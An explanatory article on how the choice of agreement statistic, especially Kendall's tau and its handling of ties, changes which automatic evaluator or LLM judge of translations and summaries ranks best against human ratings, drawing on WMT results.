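# How the choice of agreement statistic decides which AI evaluator looks most aligned with people

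## How automatic evaluators are ranked by agreement with people

An automatic evaluator is a program that scores the output of AI systems, such as translations, summaries, answers to questions and transcripts of conversations. AI developers use evaluators to compare models, pick the best of several answers and supply the training signal for new models. For most of these jobs, many evaluators are available, and they give different scores. The usual way to choose one is to collect human ratings for a sample of outputs and see which evaluator's scores match them best. Researchers call this meta-evaluation. It requires an agreement statistic, a formula that turns two sets of scores into one number for how well they match. Several are in common use, and two of them can rank different evaluators first on the same data. The choice of statistic can therefore change which evaluator is used to grade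 other models or help train them.

### Metrics, judges and reward models

The oldest evaluators are metrics. BLEU, which dates from 2002, measures how many short word sequences in a machine translation also occur in a human reference translation, and chrF does much the same with sequences of characters. Later metrics such as COMET-22 are neural networks trained on past human ratings to predict new ones. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) still used all three as baselines in a comparison of 48 evaluators. A metric normally outputs a decimal with many digits, such as 0.8137, and the trained ones almost never give two different translations exactly the same score.

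A judge is a language model prompted to score responses, and the prompt sets the format of its output. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives two typical templates. One has the judge give a whole number from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity; the other shows it two responses and has it answer only A, B or a tie. The format is more a matter of convenience than a fixed property of the model. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) averaged the digits 1 to 5, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each, without having the judge write an answer. A judge with probability 0.6 on a 4 and 0.4 on a 5 then scores 4.4, a decimal from a whole-number scale. Fine-grained scores can just as easily be converted to coarser ones. In *BenGER*, the German law benchmark of Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026), the judge marks an exam solution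 on ten dimensions that add up to 100 points; a table converts the points to a grade between 0 and 18, and a grade of 4 or more is a pass. Marking one solution once therefore yields a fine-grained score, a coarse grade and a pass-or-fail verdict, and a researcher could compare any of the three with human graders' judgments.

Reward models are the third kind. Developers train them on human preferences, typically pairs of responses in which somebody marked the better one, and then use their scores to train other models or select among their outputs. The conventional type gives a response a single number, while the newer generative type writes a critique or rationale before stating a preference, as *RightDiff* (2026) describes. Benchmarks usually compare both types by checking only which of two responses the model places higher. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), for instance, ranks them by the share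 of pairs on which they agree with the human preference. This count also includes a rule for ties. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a model that outputs numbers is right only if the preferred response gets a strictly higher score, so ties count as errors.

### Why human ratings are the yardstick

Tasks like translation and summarization have no answer key, so researchers generally treat human ratings as the gold standard, but these are slow and expensive to collect. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) timed professional translators as they rated English-to-Japanese translations. A paragraph-sized segment took about 78 seconds when raters saw one translation at a time, and showing three side by side cut the time to 54 seconds. The test covered 97 segments in ten versions each, so at the slower pace a single pass would take roughly 21 hours of expert work for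 one language pair. An automatic evaluator can score the same material for very little money. But its reliability depends on how well it agrees with human raters, and *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) points out that checking this requires the same expensive ratings. The compromise is to have people rate a sample, choose the evaluator that agrees best with them on it, and use that evaluator to score the rest.

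Most published comparisons still rank evaluators by agreement with people, but other criteria are possible. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) propose that people continue to rate outputs, with the evaluator used only to reduce how many they must rate. They rank evaluators by the fraction of human annotation each one saves, which equals a squared correlation between human and evaluator score differences. Because squaring removes the sign, an evaluator whose scores ran exactly opposite to the human ratings would save as much annotation as a perfect one, so they say their measure should not be read as agreement.

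### The grid of scores

The data for a meta-evaluation form a grid. Take $N$ systems, the models whose outputs are under review, and $M$ items, the source texts, articles or prompts to which every system responds. That makes $N \times M$ outputs. Each has a human score $h_{ij}$ and an evaluator score $m_{ij}$, where $i$ stands for the system and $j$ for the item. $N$ usually runs from a few to a few dozen and $M$ from tens to thousands. SummEval, a much-used summarization dataset, has 16 systems and 100 news articles, hence 1,600 summaries. A toy grid with two systems and three items, human score first, might look like this:

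| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 4 / 0.81 | 2 / 0.66 | 5 / 0.90 |
| System B | 3 / 0.84 | 2 / 0.59 | 4 / 0.88 |

On item 1, the evaluator ranks the two outputs in the wrong order. On item 2, it gives different scores to two outputs that the humans rated equal. Averaged over the three items, however, system A beats system B on both the human scores (3.67 against 3.00) and the evaluator's (0.79 against 0.77). The evaluator therefore identifies the better system correctly, even though it matches the human ranking of the outputs on only one of the three items.

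The same thing happens on real data, and the best-documented cases come from WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation. Every year research groups enter translation systems, people rate a selection of the translations, and a companion task ranks evaluators by how well their scores agree with the ratings. The 2025 edition covered 16 language pairs with around 20 systems each. In the results of Lavie and colleagues for the 14 pairs with reference translations, GPT-4.1, prompted as a judge, ranked first at telling which of two systems was better, with an average agreement of 0.849, but tied for 18th at telling which of two translations of the same passage was better, with 0.489. The character-counting metric chrF ranked fourth on systems, with 0.789, and second on passages, with 0.554. Which of the two is the better evaluator depends on whether it will be used to compare systems or individual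 translations.

Many WMT comparisons take their human scores from Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). Expert translators mark each error in a translation and give it a category and a severity. A minor error generally subtracts 1 point and a major error 5, so a translation with one major and two minor errors scores −7 and a flawless one scores 0. MQM scores are often exactly equal because the penalties are whole numbers and good systems now produce many flawless translations.

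WMT has changed the type of human score it uses several times. The archive WMT (2026) offers entrants contains relative rankings of translations from 2008 to 2015, single-number ratings from 2016 onwards, and MQM scores from 2020 to 2024. Most of the 2025 ratings used a cheaper protocol, in which annotators mark errors without categorizing them and then choose a score from 0 to 100. The 2026 edition keeps that scale but shows annotators three translations at once. It also adds a task in which evaluators classify a translation as error-free or not.

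### Pearson, Spearman and Kendall

Meta-evaluation mostly uses three correlation coefficients, all of which range from −1 to 1. Suppose there are $n$ outputs with human scores $h_1, \dots, h_n$ and evaluator scores $m_1, \dots, m_n$, and for now that no two scores in either list are equal.

Pearson's $r$ measures how closely the points $(h_i, m_i)$ follow a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (h_i - \bar h)(m_i - \bar m)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i - \bar h)^2 \; \sum_i (m_i - \bar m)^2}}$$

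Here $\bar h$ and $\bar m$ are the two averages. The numerator is large when outputs that are above average for the humans are also above average for the evaluator, and by similar margins. The denominator removes the units. Pearson is therefore highest when each extra human point corresponds to the same increase in the evaluator's score everywhere on the scale. The size of that increase and the starting point don't matter. A judge that marks every output exactly two points lower than the humans do still has an $r$ of 1, which is harmless for ranking outputs but bad for deciding who passes an exam. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), a comparison of judges, addresses this kind of gap by screening judges with Pearson first, then testing those that pass with Cohen's kappa, which counts matching grades and corrects for matches that would occur by chance.

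Spearman's $\rho$ replaces every score by its rank and then takes Pearson's $r$ of the ranks. Without ties this simplifies to

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the human rank and the evaluator rank of output $i$. Only order counts now, so any evaluator that puts the outputs in the human order gets 1, however unevenly it spaces them.

Kendall's $\tau$ also looks only at order, but it works pair by pair. Of the $n(n-1)/2$ possible pairs of outputs, let $C$ be the number of concordant pairs, which humans and evaluator put in the same order, and $D$ the number of discordant pairs, which they put in opposite orders. Then

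$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Kendall's $\tau$ is the share of pairs the evaluator orders correctly minus the share it orders wrongly, so a $\tau$ of 0.6 means it orders 80% of pairs correctly and 20% wrongly.

Spearman and Kendall usually give similar results, but they weight errors differently. Suppose people score five outputs 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. One evaluator scores them 5, 1, 2, 3, 4, which moves the worst output to the top and keeps the rest in order. Another scores them 3, 2, 1, 5, 4, which makes several smaller ordering errors. Each has four discordant pairs out of ten, so Kendall is 0.2 for both. Spearman is 0 for the first evaluator and 0.5 for the second because it squares the rank differences, which gives the one large displacement more weight.

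Pearson and the two rank statistics can favor different evaluators. Suppose the human scores are still 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, evaluator X outputs 1, 2, 3, 4, 100, and evaluator Y outputs 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. For X, the numerator of Pearson's formula is 200 and the denominator is $\sqrt{10 \times 7610} \approx 275.9$, so $r \approx 0.725$. For Y, the numerator is 8 and the denominator is 10, so $r = 0.80$ and Y ranks higher. Kendall's statistic ranks X higher, because all ten of X's pairs are concordant with the human scores, while Y has only eight concordant pairs because its first two and last two outputs are swapped.

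| | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator X (1, 2, 3, 4, 100) | 0.725 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Evaluator Y (2, 1, 3, 5, 4) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Y is the better evaluator by Pearson, but X is better by the other two statistics. This disagreement depends entirely on the score of 100 that X gave the last output. If that score were 20, the two evaluators would tie on Pearson at exactly 0.80. If it were at least 5 but below 20, X would be better on all three statistics.

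Neither answer is a mistake. A developer who generates five answers and keeps the one with the highest score should use X, since X finds the best output and Y picks the second best. But a developer who averages scores over many outputs to compare two systems has good reason to avoid X, because a single score of 100 would dominate the average. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, advise reporting both Pearson and Kendall when linear correspondence and correct ranking both matter. They illustrate the difference with two invented metrics. The first is noisy but roughly linear overall, and it does much better on Pearson than on Kendall. The second ranks outputs perfectly but has a curved relationship to the human scores, so it does much better on Kendall. Spearman was high for both.

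*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that tests AI models for unwanted behaviour such as sabotage, using a judge model that scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears. To see which judge to trust, the team labelled 40 transcripts by hand and compared 11 models' scores with those labels by Spearman correlation. Claude Opus 4.1 came first with 0.86 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 second with 0.75, partly, they think, because they had refined the judge's prompt on those two models' mistakes. But their headline result for each tested model was the share of transcripts that scored 7 or more. For that result, it matters whether the judge and the human labels put a transcript on the same side of 7, but not how the judge orders transcripts within the low range. The team noted this and separately checked how often Opus 4.1 and the human labels agreed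 on low, medium and high scores, which Spearman correlation doesn't show.

### Five kinds of pair

Real scores contain ties, and then concordant and discordant pairs no longer cover every case. Three more counts complete the set: $T_h$, the pairs tied only in the human scores; $T_m$, the pairs tied only in the evaluator's scores; and $T_{hm}$, the pairs tied in both. For any two outputs, the combination of human and evaluator order decides where the pair belongs:

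| | Evaluator: first lower | Evaluator: equal | Evaluator: first higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans: first lower | $C$ | $T_m$ | $D$ |
| Humans: equal | $T_h$ | $T_{hm}$ | $T_h$ |
| Humans: first higher | $D$ | $T_m$ | $C$ |

The five counts always add up to $n(n-1)/2$. For example, human scores 1, 1, 1, 2, 3 and evaluator scores 4, 4, 6, 5, 6 form ten pairs, with $C = 5$, $D = 1$, $T_h = 2$, $T_m = 1$ and $T_{hm} = 1$. Kendall's formula gives $(5-1)/10 = 0.4$, but leaving the four tied pairs out of the denominator gives $(5-1)/6 \approx 0.67$.

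### The choices inside the number

Reporting that an evaluator "correlates 0.6 with humans" does not specify which correlation coefficient was used or how the scores were grouped. In *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024) combined the three coefficients with four ways of grouping scores to get 12 measures, then ranked 32 evaluators of generated text by each. On SummEval, no two measures produced the same ranking. Gao, Hu and colleagues also criticize some studies for being unclear about which measure they used.

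The first of these decisions is whether a statistic ignores ties, penalizes them or gives credit for the ones that match. The second is which scores to compare, since the same grid allows a comparison of all outputs at once, of outputs for the same item only, or of whole systems by their averages. The third is whether the size of a difference matters. A pair of outputs that the humans rated almost equal can count as much as a pair they rated far apart, or less, and a narrow win for one system can count the same as a decisive one.

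When evaluators give verdicts rather than scores, the agreement statistic has to account for chance and rare classes. Two raters who both say "yes" most of the time will often agree by chance. Norman (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a standard test of judges, and found that agreement was 33 to 41 percentage points lower when measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, than by exact matches. Agreement also depends on whose ratings count as human. Narayanan compared one judge with two panels that had rated the same 1,600 SummEval summaries, and its Pearson correlation was between 0.43 and 0.61 with the three experts and between 0.03 and 0.07 with the five crowdworkers. Finally, the choice of statistic depends on what the evaluator will be used for. A reward model that picks one of several answers to the same prompt needs to identify the best one, and a correlation over thousands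 of unrelated outputs may be a poor measure of that ability.

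## How Kendall's tau treats tied scores

The basic formula for Kendall's $\tau$ assumes that no two outputs have the same score. When scores tie, the numerator usually remains $C - D$, the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs. A tied pair can stay in the denominator, drop out of it, or count as an error. On WMT data from 2022, this choice determined whether a GPT-4 judge ranked first or fifteenth among 18 translation evaluators.

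### Six versions of the formula

The table below gives the formula for each version in terms of the five counts: $C$, $D$, $T_h$ (pairs tied only by the humans), $T_m$ (tied only by the evaluator) and $T_{hm}$ (tied by both). In $\tau_c$, $n$ is the number of outputs and $k$ is the smaller of the number of distinct human scores and the number of distinct evaluator scores. The last column, which follows Deutsch and colleagues, lists the years in which WMT used each version to compare evaluators on individual translations.

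| Statistic | Formula | Used at WMT |
|---|---|---|
| $\tau_a$ | $\dfrac{C-D}{C+D+T_h+T_m+T_{hm}}$ | never |
| $\tau_b$ | $\dfrac{C-D}{\sqrt{(C+D+T_h)(C+D+T_m)}}$ | 2021–2022 |
| $\tau_c$ | $\dfrac{2(C-D)}{n^2(k-1)/k}$ | never |
| $\tau_{10}$ | $\dfrac{C-D-T_m}{C+D+T_m}$ | 2010–2012, 2017–2020 |
| $\tau_{13}$ | $\dfrac{C-D}{C+D}$ | 2013 |
| $\tau_{14}$ | $\dfrac{C-D}{C+D+T_m}$ | 2014–2016 |

$\tau_a$ divides by the total number of pairs, including tied ones, so even an exact copy of the human scores gets less than 1 if the human scores contain any ties. If 6 of 15 pairs are tied in the human scores, the highest possible $\tau_a$ is 9/15, or 0.6.

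$\tau_b$ corrects for this. Its denominator is the geometric mean of two counts: the pairs that the evaluator separated ($C+D+T_h$) and the pairs that the humans separated ($C+D+T_m$). For an exact copy of the human scores both counts equal $C$, and the result is 1. $\tau_c$ makes a similar correction by another route. It divides $C-D$ by $n^2(k-1)/2k$, which is the number of untied pairs there would be if the outputs fell evenly into $k$ levels. (Deutsch and colleagues print $\tau_c$ without the factor of 2, which halves every value but leaves the rankings unchanged.)

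The other three come from WMT, and the subscript is the year WMT introduced them. All three leave out every pair that the humans tied, so neither $T_h$ nor $T_{hm}$ appears. They differ only in what happens when the evaluator ties a pair that the humans separated. $\tau_{10}$ counts this as a discordant pair, $\tau_{13}$ ignores it, and $\tau_{14}$ adds it to the denominator only, which moves the result toward zero. If $t = T_m/(C+D+T_m)$ is the share of human-separated pairs that the evaluator ties, then

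$$\tau_{14} = (1-t)\,\tau_{13}, \qquad \tau_{10} = \tau_{14} - t$$

For an evaluator that never ties, $t$ is 0 and all three give the same score. But an evaluator that ties half of these pairs and orders 80% of the rest correctly gets 0.6 under $\tau_{13}$, 0.3 under $\tau_{14}$ and −0.2 under $\tau_{10}$.

### Why WMT left out human ties

In the early 2010s, WMT's raters ranked five translations of a sentence at a time and could give two translations the same rank. Most evaluators output decimals, so they would give slightly different scores even to translations that a rater had ranked equally. According to Deutsch and colleagues, the organizers of the 2010 edition did not want to penalize these small differences, so they excluded human ties. However, they counted the evaluator's own ties as full errors.

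In *Results of the WMT13 Metrics Shared Task*, Macháček and Bojar (2013) thought an evaluator should be penalized less for giving two translations equal scores than for strongly disagreeing with the humans. They therefore dropped evaluator ties from the formula as well, which produced $\tau_{13}$. This version was used for only one year. *Results of the WMT14 Metrics Shared Task* (Macháček and Bojar, 2014) explained that developers could improve an evaluator's result by having it tie the hard pairs, so that only the easy ones counted.

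One of the 2014 entries demonstrated the problem. The developers of DiscoTK-light-kool deliberately had it give all translations of most sentences the same score. Here are its averages for translation into English, next to those of the best ordinary evaluator:

| | $\tau_{10}$ | $\tau_{13}$ | $\tau_{14}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiscoTK-party-tuned | 0.386 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| DiscoTK-light-kool | −0.996 | 0.676 | 0.002 |

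DiscoTK-light-kool's $\tau_{14}$ and $\tau_{10}$ differ by $t$, about 0.998, so it ordered only about two pairs in a thousand. It got most of those right, and $\tau_{13}$ placed it first by a wide margin. The estimate was also very noisy, with a 95% interval of ±0.256, against ±0.013 for the ordinary evaluator. In a slide on the history of the task, WMT (2016) called the three formulas "slightly different variants regarding ties". That is fair for evaluators that seldom tie, but DiscoTK-light-kool's scores under the three formulas ranged over most of the scale.

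In 2014, Macháček and Bojar also considered bringing human ties in. Under the version they examined, an evaluator would get credit for a tie that matched a human tie:

$$\frac{C - D + T_{hm}}{C+D+T_h+T_m+T_{hm}}$$

They decided against it because it too could be gamed. On a hard pair, a tie would be the safest choice, since it could never subtract from the numerator and had a good chance of matching a human tie. An evaluator that gave every translation the same score would get a result equal to the share of human ties, and they calculated that this would have made it one of the best entries of 2013. The other entries were weak, and the best of them averaged only 0.257 for translation into English. The objection matters somewhat less as evaluators improve, but a useless evaluator would still get a result well above zero.

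In 2017, WMT returned to $\tau_{10}$ and began using the human scores in a new way, which *Results of the WMT18 Metrics Shared Task* (Ma, Bojar and Graham, 2018) describes. Raters now scored each translation separately from 0 to 100. The standard procedure called for at least 15 ratings of each translation, but there weren't enough ratings for that, so the organizers used the scores only to decide which of two translations was better. They kept only pairs whose scores were more than 25 points apart, the distance between the marks on the raters' scale. In 2018 this removed between 52% and 71% of the pairs, depending on the languages.

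That filter removed all human ties and left only pairs in which the humans had seen a large difference, so Ma and colleagues thought it made sense to penalize evaluators for scoring a pair as tied. This is a reasonable argument for $\tau_{10}$, but it only applies to data filtered this way. The change was also easy to miss because an error in the 2017 report meant that only the evaluation scripts reflected it.

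Freitag, Rei and colleagues (2021) changed the human scores again in *Results of the WMT21 Metrics Shared Task*, replacing the 0-to-100 ratings with expert MQM scores for the main comparison. The older ratings had placed human translations below many machine translations and agreed with the experts less well than most of the automatic evaluators did. The statistic for individual translations became $\tau_b$.

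Expert scores weaken the original reason for leaving out human ties. A hurried rater who gives two translations the same rank may just not have looked closely. If a professional translator searches both for errors and finds none, the translations are probably about equally good, and Deutsch and colleagues argue that an evaluator should get credit for recognizing this. $\tau_b$ gives very little credit, because a matched tie adds nothing to the numerator and only keeps the pair out of $T_h$, which would have made the denominator larger.

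### One wrong pair against six

Deutsch and colleagues illustrate the problem with six outputs and two invented evaluators:

| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 | Output 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans ($h$) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Evaluator $m_1$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Evaluator $m_2$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Six outputs make 15 pairs, which fall into four groups:

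| Pairs | Humans | $m_1$ | $m_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 6 pairs among outputs 1–4 | equal | equal: 6 in $T_{hm}$ | different: 6 in $T_h$ |
| The 4 pairs of outputs 1–4 with output 5 | output 5 higher | 4 in $C$ | 4 in $C$ |
| The 4 pairs of outputs 1–4 with output 6 | output 6 higher | 4 in $C$ | 4 in $C$ |
| Outputs 5 and 6 | output 6 higher | 1 in $D$ | 1 in $C$ |

So $m_1$ has $C=8$, $D=1$ and $T_{hm}=6$. Its one mistake is swapping the top two outputs. $m_2$ has $C=9$, $D=0$ and $T_h=6$. It agrees with the humans on every pair they ordered, but it also gives different scores to the six pairs they tied. If breaking a tie counts as a mistake, $m_2$ is wrong on six of the 15 pairs.

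Here are the results, with an exact copy of the human scores for comparison:

| | $m_1$ | $m_2$ | Exact copy of $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\tau_a$ | 7/15 = 0.47 | 9/15 = 0.60 | 0.60 |
| $\tau_b$ | 7/9 = 0.78 | 9/√135 = 0.77 | 1.00 |
| $\tau_c$ | 14/24 = 0.58 | 18/24 = 0.75 | 0.75 |
| $\tau_{10}$, $\tau_{13}$ and $\tau_{14}$ | 7/9 = 0.78 | 9/9 = 1.00 | 1.00 |

Five of the six formulas rank $m_2$ higher and give it the same score as a perfect evaluator. The WMT formulas first remove the six human ties. Of the nine remaining pairs, $m_2$ gets all nine right, while $m_1$ gets eight right and one wrong. $\tau_a$ and $\tau_c$ keep the ties, but a matched tie and a false difference have the same effect on them, so the result again depends only on $C - D$, which is 7 for $m_1$ and 9 for $m_2$.

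$\tau_b$ penalizes the false differences, since they raise the denominator for $m_2$ from 9 to $\sqrt{15 \times 9} \approx 11.6$. But all six together lower $m_2$'s score only about as much as the single swap lowers $m_1$'s, so the two evaluators score almost the same. The version that Macháček and Bojar rejected in 2014 separates them clearly, giving 13/15 = 0.87 for $m_1$ and 9/15 = 0.60 for $m_2$.

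The metric $m_1$ may not be better for every purpose. Someone who wants only the best output should prefer $m_2$, which ranks output 6 first, whereas $m_1$ ranks output 5 first. But $m_2$ is a poor guide for someone who wants to know whether a new translation is better than the old one, because it scores some outputs higher than others that experts consider equally good. None of the six formulas gives that user much reason to choose $m_1$.

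### Why ties became common

Ties mattered less when human and metric scores were both fine-grained, but MQM scores are coarse by design. *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task* (Freitag, Rei and colleagues, 2022) used only four penalties for English–German and Chinese–English: the usual 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one, 0.1 for a punctuation slip, and 25 for a translation too garbled to analyze. Annotators marked at most five errors per passage, and only one annotator rated each passage, so scores were not averaged into in-between values.

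Some newer evaluators are just as coarse. MaTESe, one of the 2022 entries, is a trained model that marks errors in a translation, labels each one minor or major, and adds up the MQM penalties. GEMBA, which appeared later, prompts GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 for a quality score and gets back a small set of round numbers. Regression models such as Metric-X, a language model with 30 billion parameters fine-tuned on human ratings, output decimals instead. Deutsch and colleagues counted how often each of them gave two translations of the same passage equal scores:

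| Share of pairs tied | Human MQM scores | Humans, both error-free | GEMBA with GPT-4 | GEMBA with GPT-3.5 | MaTESe | COMET-22 | Metric-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 53% | 40% | 69.6% | 60.3% | 71.9% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Chinese–English | 42% | 32% | 46.9% | 56.6% | 39.6% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| English–Russian | 44% | 29% | 60.1% | 50.9% | 80.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The error-free column gives a share of all pairs, so three quarters of the English–German ties are between two flawless translations. A formula that excludes human ties discards more than half of the English–German data. It is also used to compare evaluators that almost never tie with evaluators that tie more often than the humans do. Deutsch and colleagues expect human ties to become more frequent as translation systems improve and produce more flawless translations.

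### First place under one formula, fifteenth under another

Deutsch and colleagues then ranked 18 evaluators, including a dummy that gave every translation the same score, on the English–German data from 2022. For each source passage, they calculated each statistic over the translations by different systems, then averaged the results across passages. The last column of the table shows tie-calibrated accuracy, the share of pairs that an evaluator orders or ties as the humans did when its score differences within a threshold count as ties. Ranks are in brackets.

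| | $\tau_b$ | $\tau_{10}$ | $\tau_{13}$ | $\tau_{14}$ | Tie-calibrated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEMBA with GPT-4 | 0.322 (1) | −0.367 (15) | 0.487 (1) | 0.237 (10) | 0.573 (6) |
| MaTESe | 0.281 (2) | −0.459 (16) | 0.391 (2) | 0.171 (13) | 0.582 (4) |
| Metric-X | 0.270 (4) | 0.381 (1) | 0.385 (3) | 0.384 (1) | 0.605 (1) |
| COMET-22 | 0.258 (5) | 0.366 (2) | 0.371 (5) | 0.370 (2) | 0.594 (3) |

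GEMBA with GPT-4 and MaTESe take the first two places under $\tau_b$ and $\tau_{13}$. Under $\tau_{10}$ they fall to 15th and 16th, below GEMBA with GPT-3.5 and just above the dummy and a version of MaTESe that uses no reference translation, while Metric-X rises from fourth to first. The metric scores and human ratings are the same in all three rankings. A WMT organizer would have concluded from the 2020 formula that prompting GPT-4 was one of the worst ways to evaluate a translation, and from the 2021 formula that it was the best.

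Nearly all of the fall comes from ties. For GEMBA with GPT-4, the difference between $\tau_{14}$ and $\tau_{10}$ is 0.604, so on an average passage the evaluator tied about 60% of the pairs that the humans had separated. The figure is 63% for MaTESe and 0.3% for Metric-X. $\tau_{10}$ counts each of these ties as if the evaluator had chosen the worse translation. That made some sense in 2018, when all the pairs were at least 25 points apart. Here many pairs differ by a single minor error, and missing that difference is much less serious than getting the order wrong.

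The high ranks of GEMBA with GPT-4 under $\tau_{13}$ and $\tau_b$ are not very convincing either. Its $\tau_{13}$ of 0.487 covers only the pairs it scored differently, which are probably the easier ones. On all human-separated pairs, which $\tau_{14}$ measures, Metric-X leads 0.384 to 0.237. Metric-X also ranks first under $\tau_a$, $\tau_c$ and tie-calibrated accuracy. Most of the evidence therefore supports ranking it above the GPT-4 judge on this data, though by far less than $\tau_{10}$ suggests.

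The English–Russian results have the same pattern. Among 17 evaluators, GEMBA with GPT-4 is first under $\tau_b$, 13th under $\tau_{10}$ and sixth under tie-calibrated accuracy, while Metric-X is second under $\tau_b$ and first under the other two. To check whether the whole-number MQM penalties were responsible, Deutsch and colleagues repeated the English–Russian analysis with penalties divided by translation length, which breaks many ties between imperfect translations. The share of tied pairs fell only from 44% to 37%, because flawless translations still tied at zero, and $\tau_b$ continued to favor GEMBA with GPT-4.

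The official WMT ranking for 2022 didn't depend much on how Kendall's tau treats ties. GEMBA was not an entrant, and Freitag and colleagues averaged each evaluator's rank over 201 comparisons, partly to limit the effect of any one correlation's quirks. Per-passage $\tau_b$ made up about 6% of the total weight. Metric-X came first, COMET-22 second and MaTESe sixth.

### Items that drop out of the average

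MaTESe's second place under $\tau_b$ has another cause besides how the formula handles single pairs. If an evaluator gives every translation of a passage the same score, $C$, $D$ and $T_h$ are all zero, so the denominator of $\tau_b$ is zero and the passage has no result. The same happens if the humans give every translation the same score. The software leaves such passages out of the average. Deutsch and colleagues call this the NaN problem, after the "not a number" value that programs return when they divide zero by zero.

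A small example shows why this matters. Three systems translate two passages, and the evaluator scores them in decimals:

| | System A | System B | System C | $\tau_b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage 1, humans | −5 | −1 | 0 | |
| Passage 1, evaluator | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 1 |
| Passage 2, humans | −1 | 0 | −5 | |
| Passage 2, evaluator | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 1/3 |

The average is 0.67. If the evaluator's scores are rounded to one decimal, Passage 1 becomes 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, and its $\tau_b$ remains 1. Passage 2 becomes 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8, so its $\tau_b$ is undefined and it drops out of the average. The average rises to 1.0, although the rounded scores contain less information than the originals.

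The effect on the real data was large. Experts rated 1,315 English–German passages in 2022. The average for Metric-X covered 1,133 of them, presumably because, on most of the others, the experts had given every translation the same score. The average for MaTESe covered only 773. MaTESe led 0.281 to 0.270 on these different sets, but when Deutsch and colleagues recalculated both averages on the same 773 passages, Metric-X led 0.296 to 0.281.

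The passages left out of MaTESe's average were harder than the rest. Metric-X averaged 0.296 on the 773 passages counted for both metrics and 0.270 on all 1,133 of its own, which implies an average of about 0.21 on the 360 counted only for Metric-X. MaTESe failed to separate any of the translations of those 360 passages, but this did not lower its average.

Undefined results could be counted as zero, which would give MaTESe an average of about 0.165 over all 1,315 passages and Metric-X about 0.233. Deutsch and colleagues point out that this is unfair in the opposite direction, because a zero would lower an evaluator's average even when the evaluator was exactly right. This happens when the experts found no errors in any of the translations and the evaluator gave all of them the same score.

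Pearson and Spearman correlations are also undefined for constant scores, because they divide by the spread of the scores. Of the six versions of $\tau$, only $\tau_a$ always has a value. $\tau_{10}$ and $\tau_{14}$ are undefined for a passage only when the humans tied all its translations. Such a passage is dropped for every evaluator, so these two versions still compare evaluators on the same passages. Anyone who averages a correlation over items should report how many items each average includes, or restrict the comparison to items for which every evaluator has a value.

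### Gains from adding or breaking ties

With several of these formulas, a developer can raise an evaluator's result without improving its judgment. Suppose humans ranked one item above the other in each of 100 pairs, and the evaluator orders 60 pairs correctly and 40 wrongly. In 20 of these pairs, the evaluator's two scores are so close that their order is effectively random, with ten right and ten wrong. If the developer rounds the scores so that these 20 pairs become ties, the counts change from $C=60$, $D=40$ to $C=50$, $D=30$, $T_m=20$.

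| | Fine scores, no ties | Rounded scores, 20 ties |
|---|---|---|
| $\tau_a$ | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| $\tau_b$ | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| $\tau_{10}$ | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| $\tau_{13}$ | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| $\tau_{14}$ | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Rounding an evaluator's scores raises its measured agreement under $\tau_b$ and $\tau_{13}$ but lowers it sharply under $\tau_{10}$. A developer can also do the reverse and break ties at random in an evaluator's coarse scores, which raises agreement under $\tau_{10}$ and lowers it under $\tau_b$ and $\tau_{13}$.

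Deutsch and colleagues tried both on the English–German data. To add ties, they divided the range of Metric-X's scores into buckets of equal width and replaced each score with its bucket number. With few buckets, $\tau_b$ rose far above its original value, partly because many passages had all their translations in one bucket and dropped out of the average. These tended to be the difficult passages, since translations of similar quality get similar scores. The 2022 rules did not account for how many passages an average covered, so an entrant could have used this trick to score better on that statistic.

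Breaking ties at random raised $\tau_{10}$ from −0.459 to about 0.15 for MaTESe and from −0.344 to about 0.15 for GEMBA with GPT-3.5. COMET-22, which had almost no ties, gained about 0.005. Random choices turn about half of the tied pairs into concordant ones and half into discordant ones, so the new $\tau_{10}$ should be close to the old $\tau_{14}$, which was 0.171 for MaTESe and 0.189 for GEMBA with GPT-3.5. An evaluator that can't tell which of two translations is better can therefore expect a higher $\tau_{10}$ from guessing than from scoring them as tied.

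The same issue arises when a language-model judge can report its scores in more than one format. Narayanan's judge averaged the digits 1 to 5, weighted by their probabilities, so it produced decimals, which rarely tie, instead of the whole numbers an ordinary prompt would have produced. The extra digits may well contain real information about quality, but a higher $\tau_{10}$ wouldn't show that, because random digits would raise it too. A fairer check is to break the ties in the whole-number scores at random and see whether the decimals still get a higher $\tau_{10}$.

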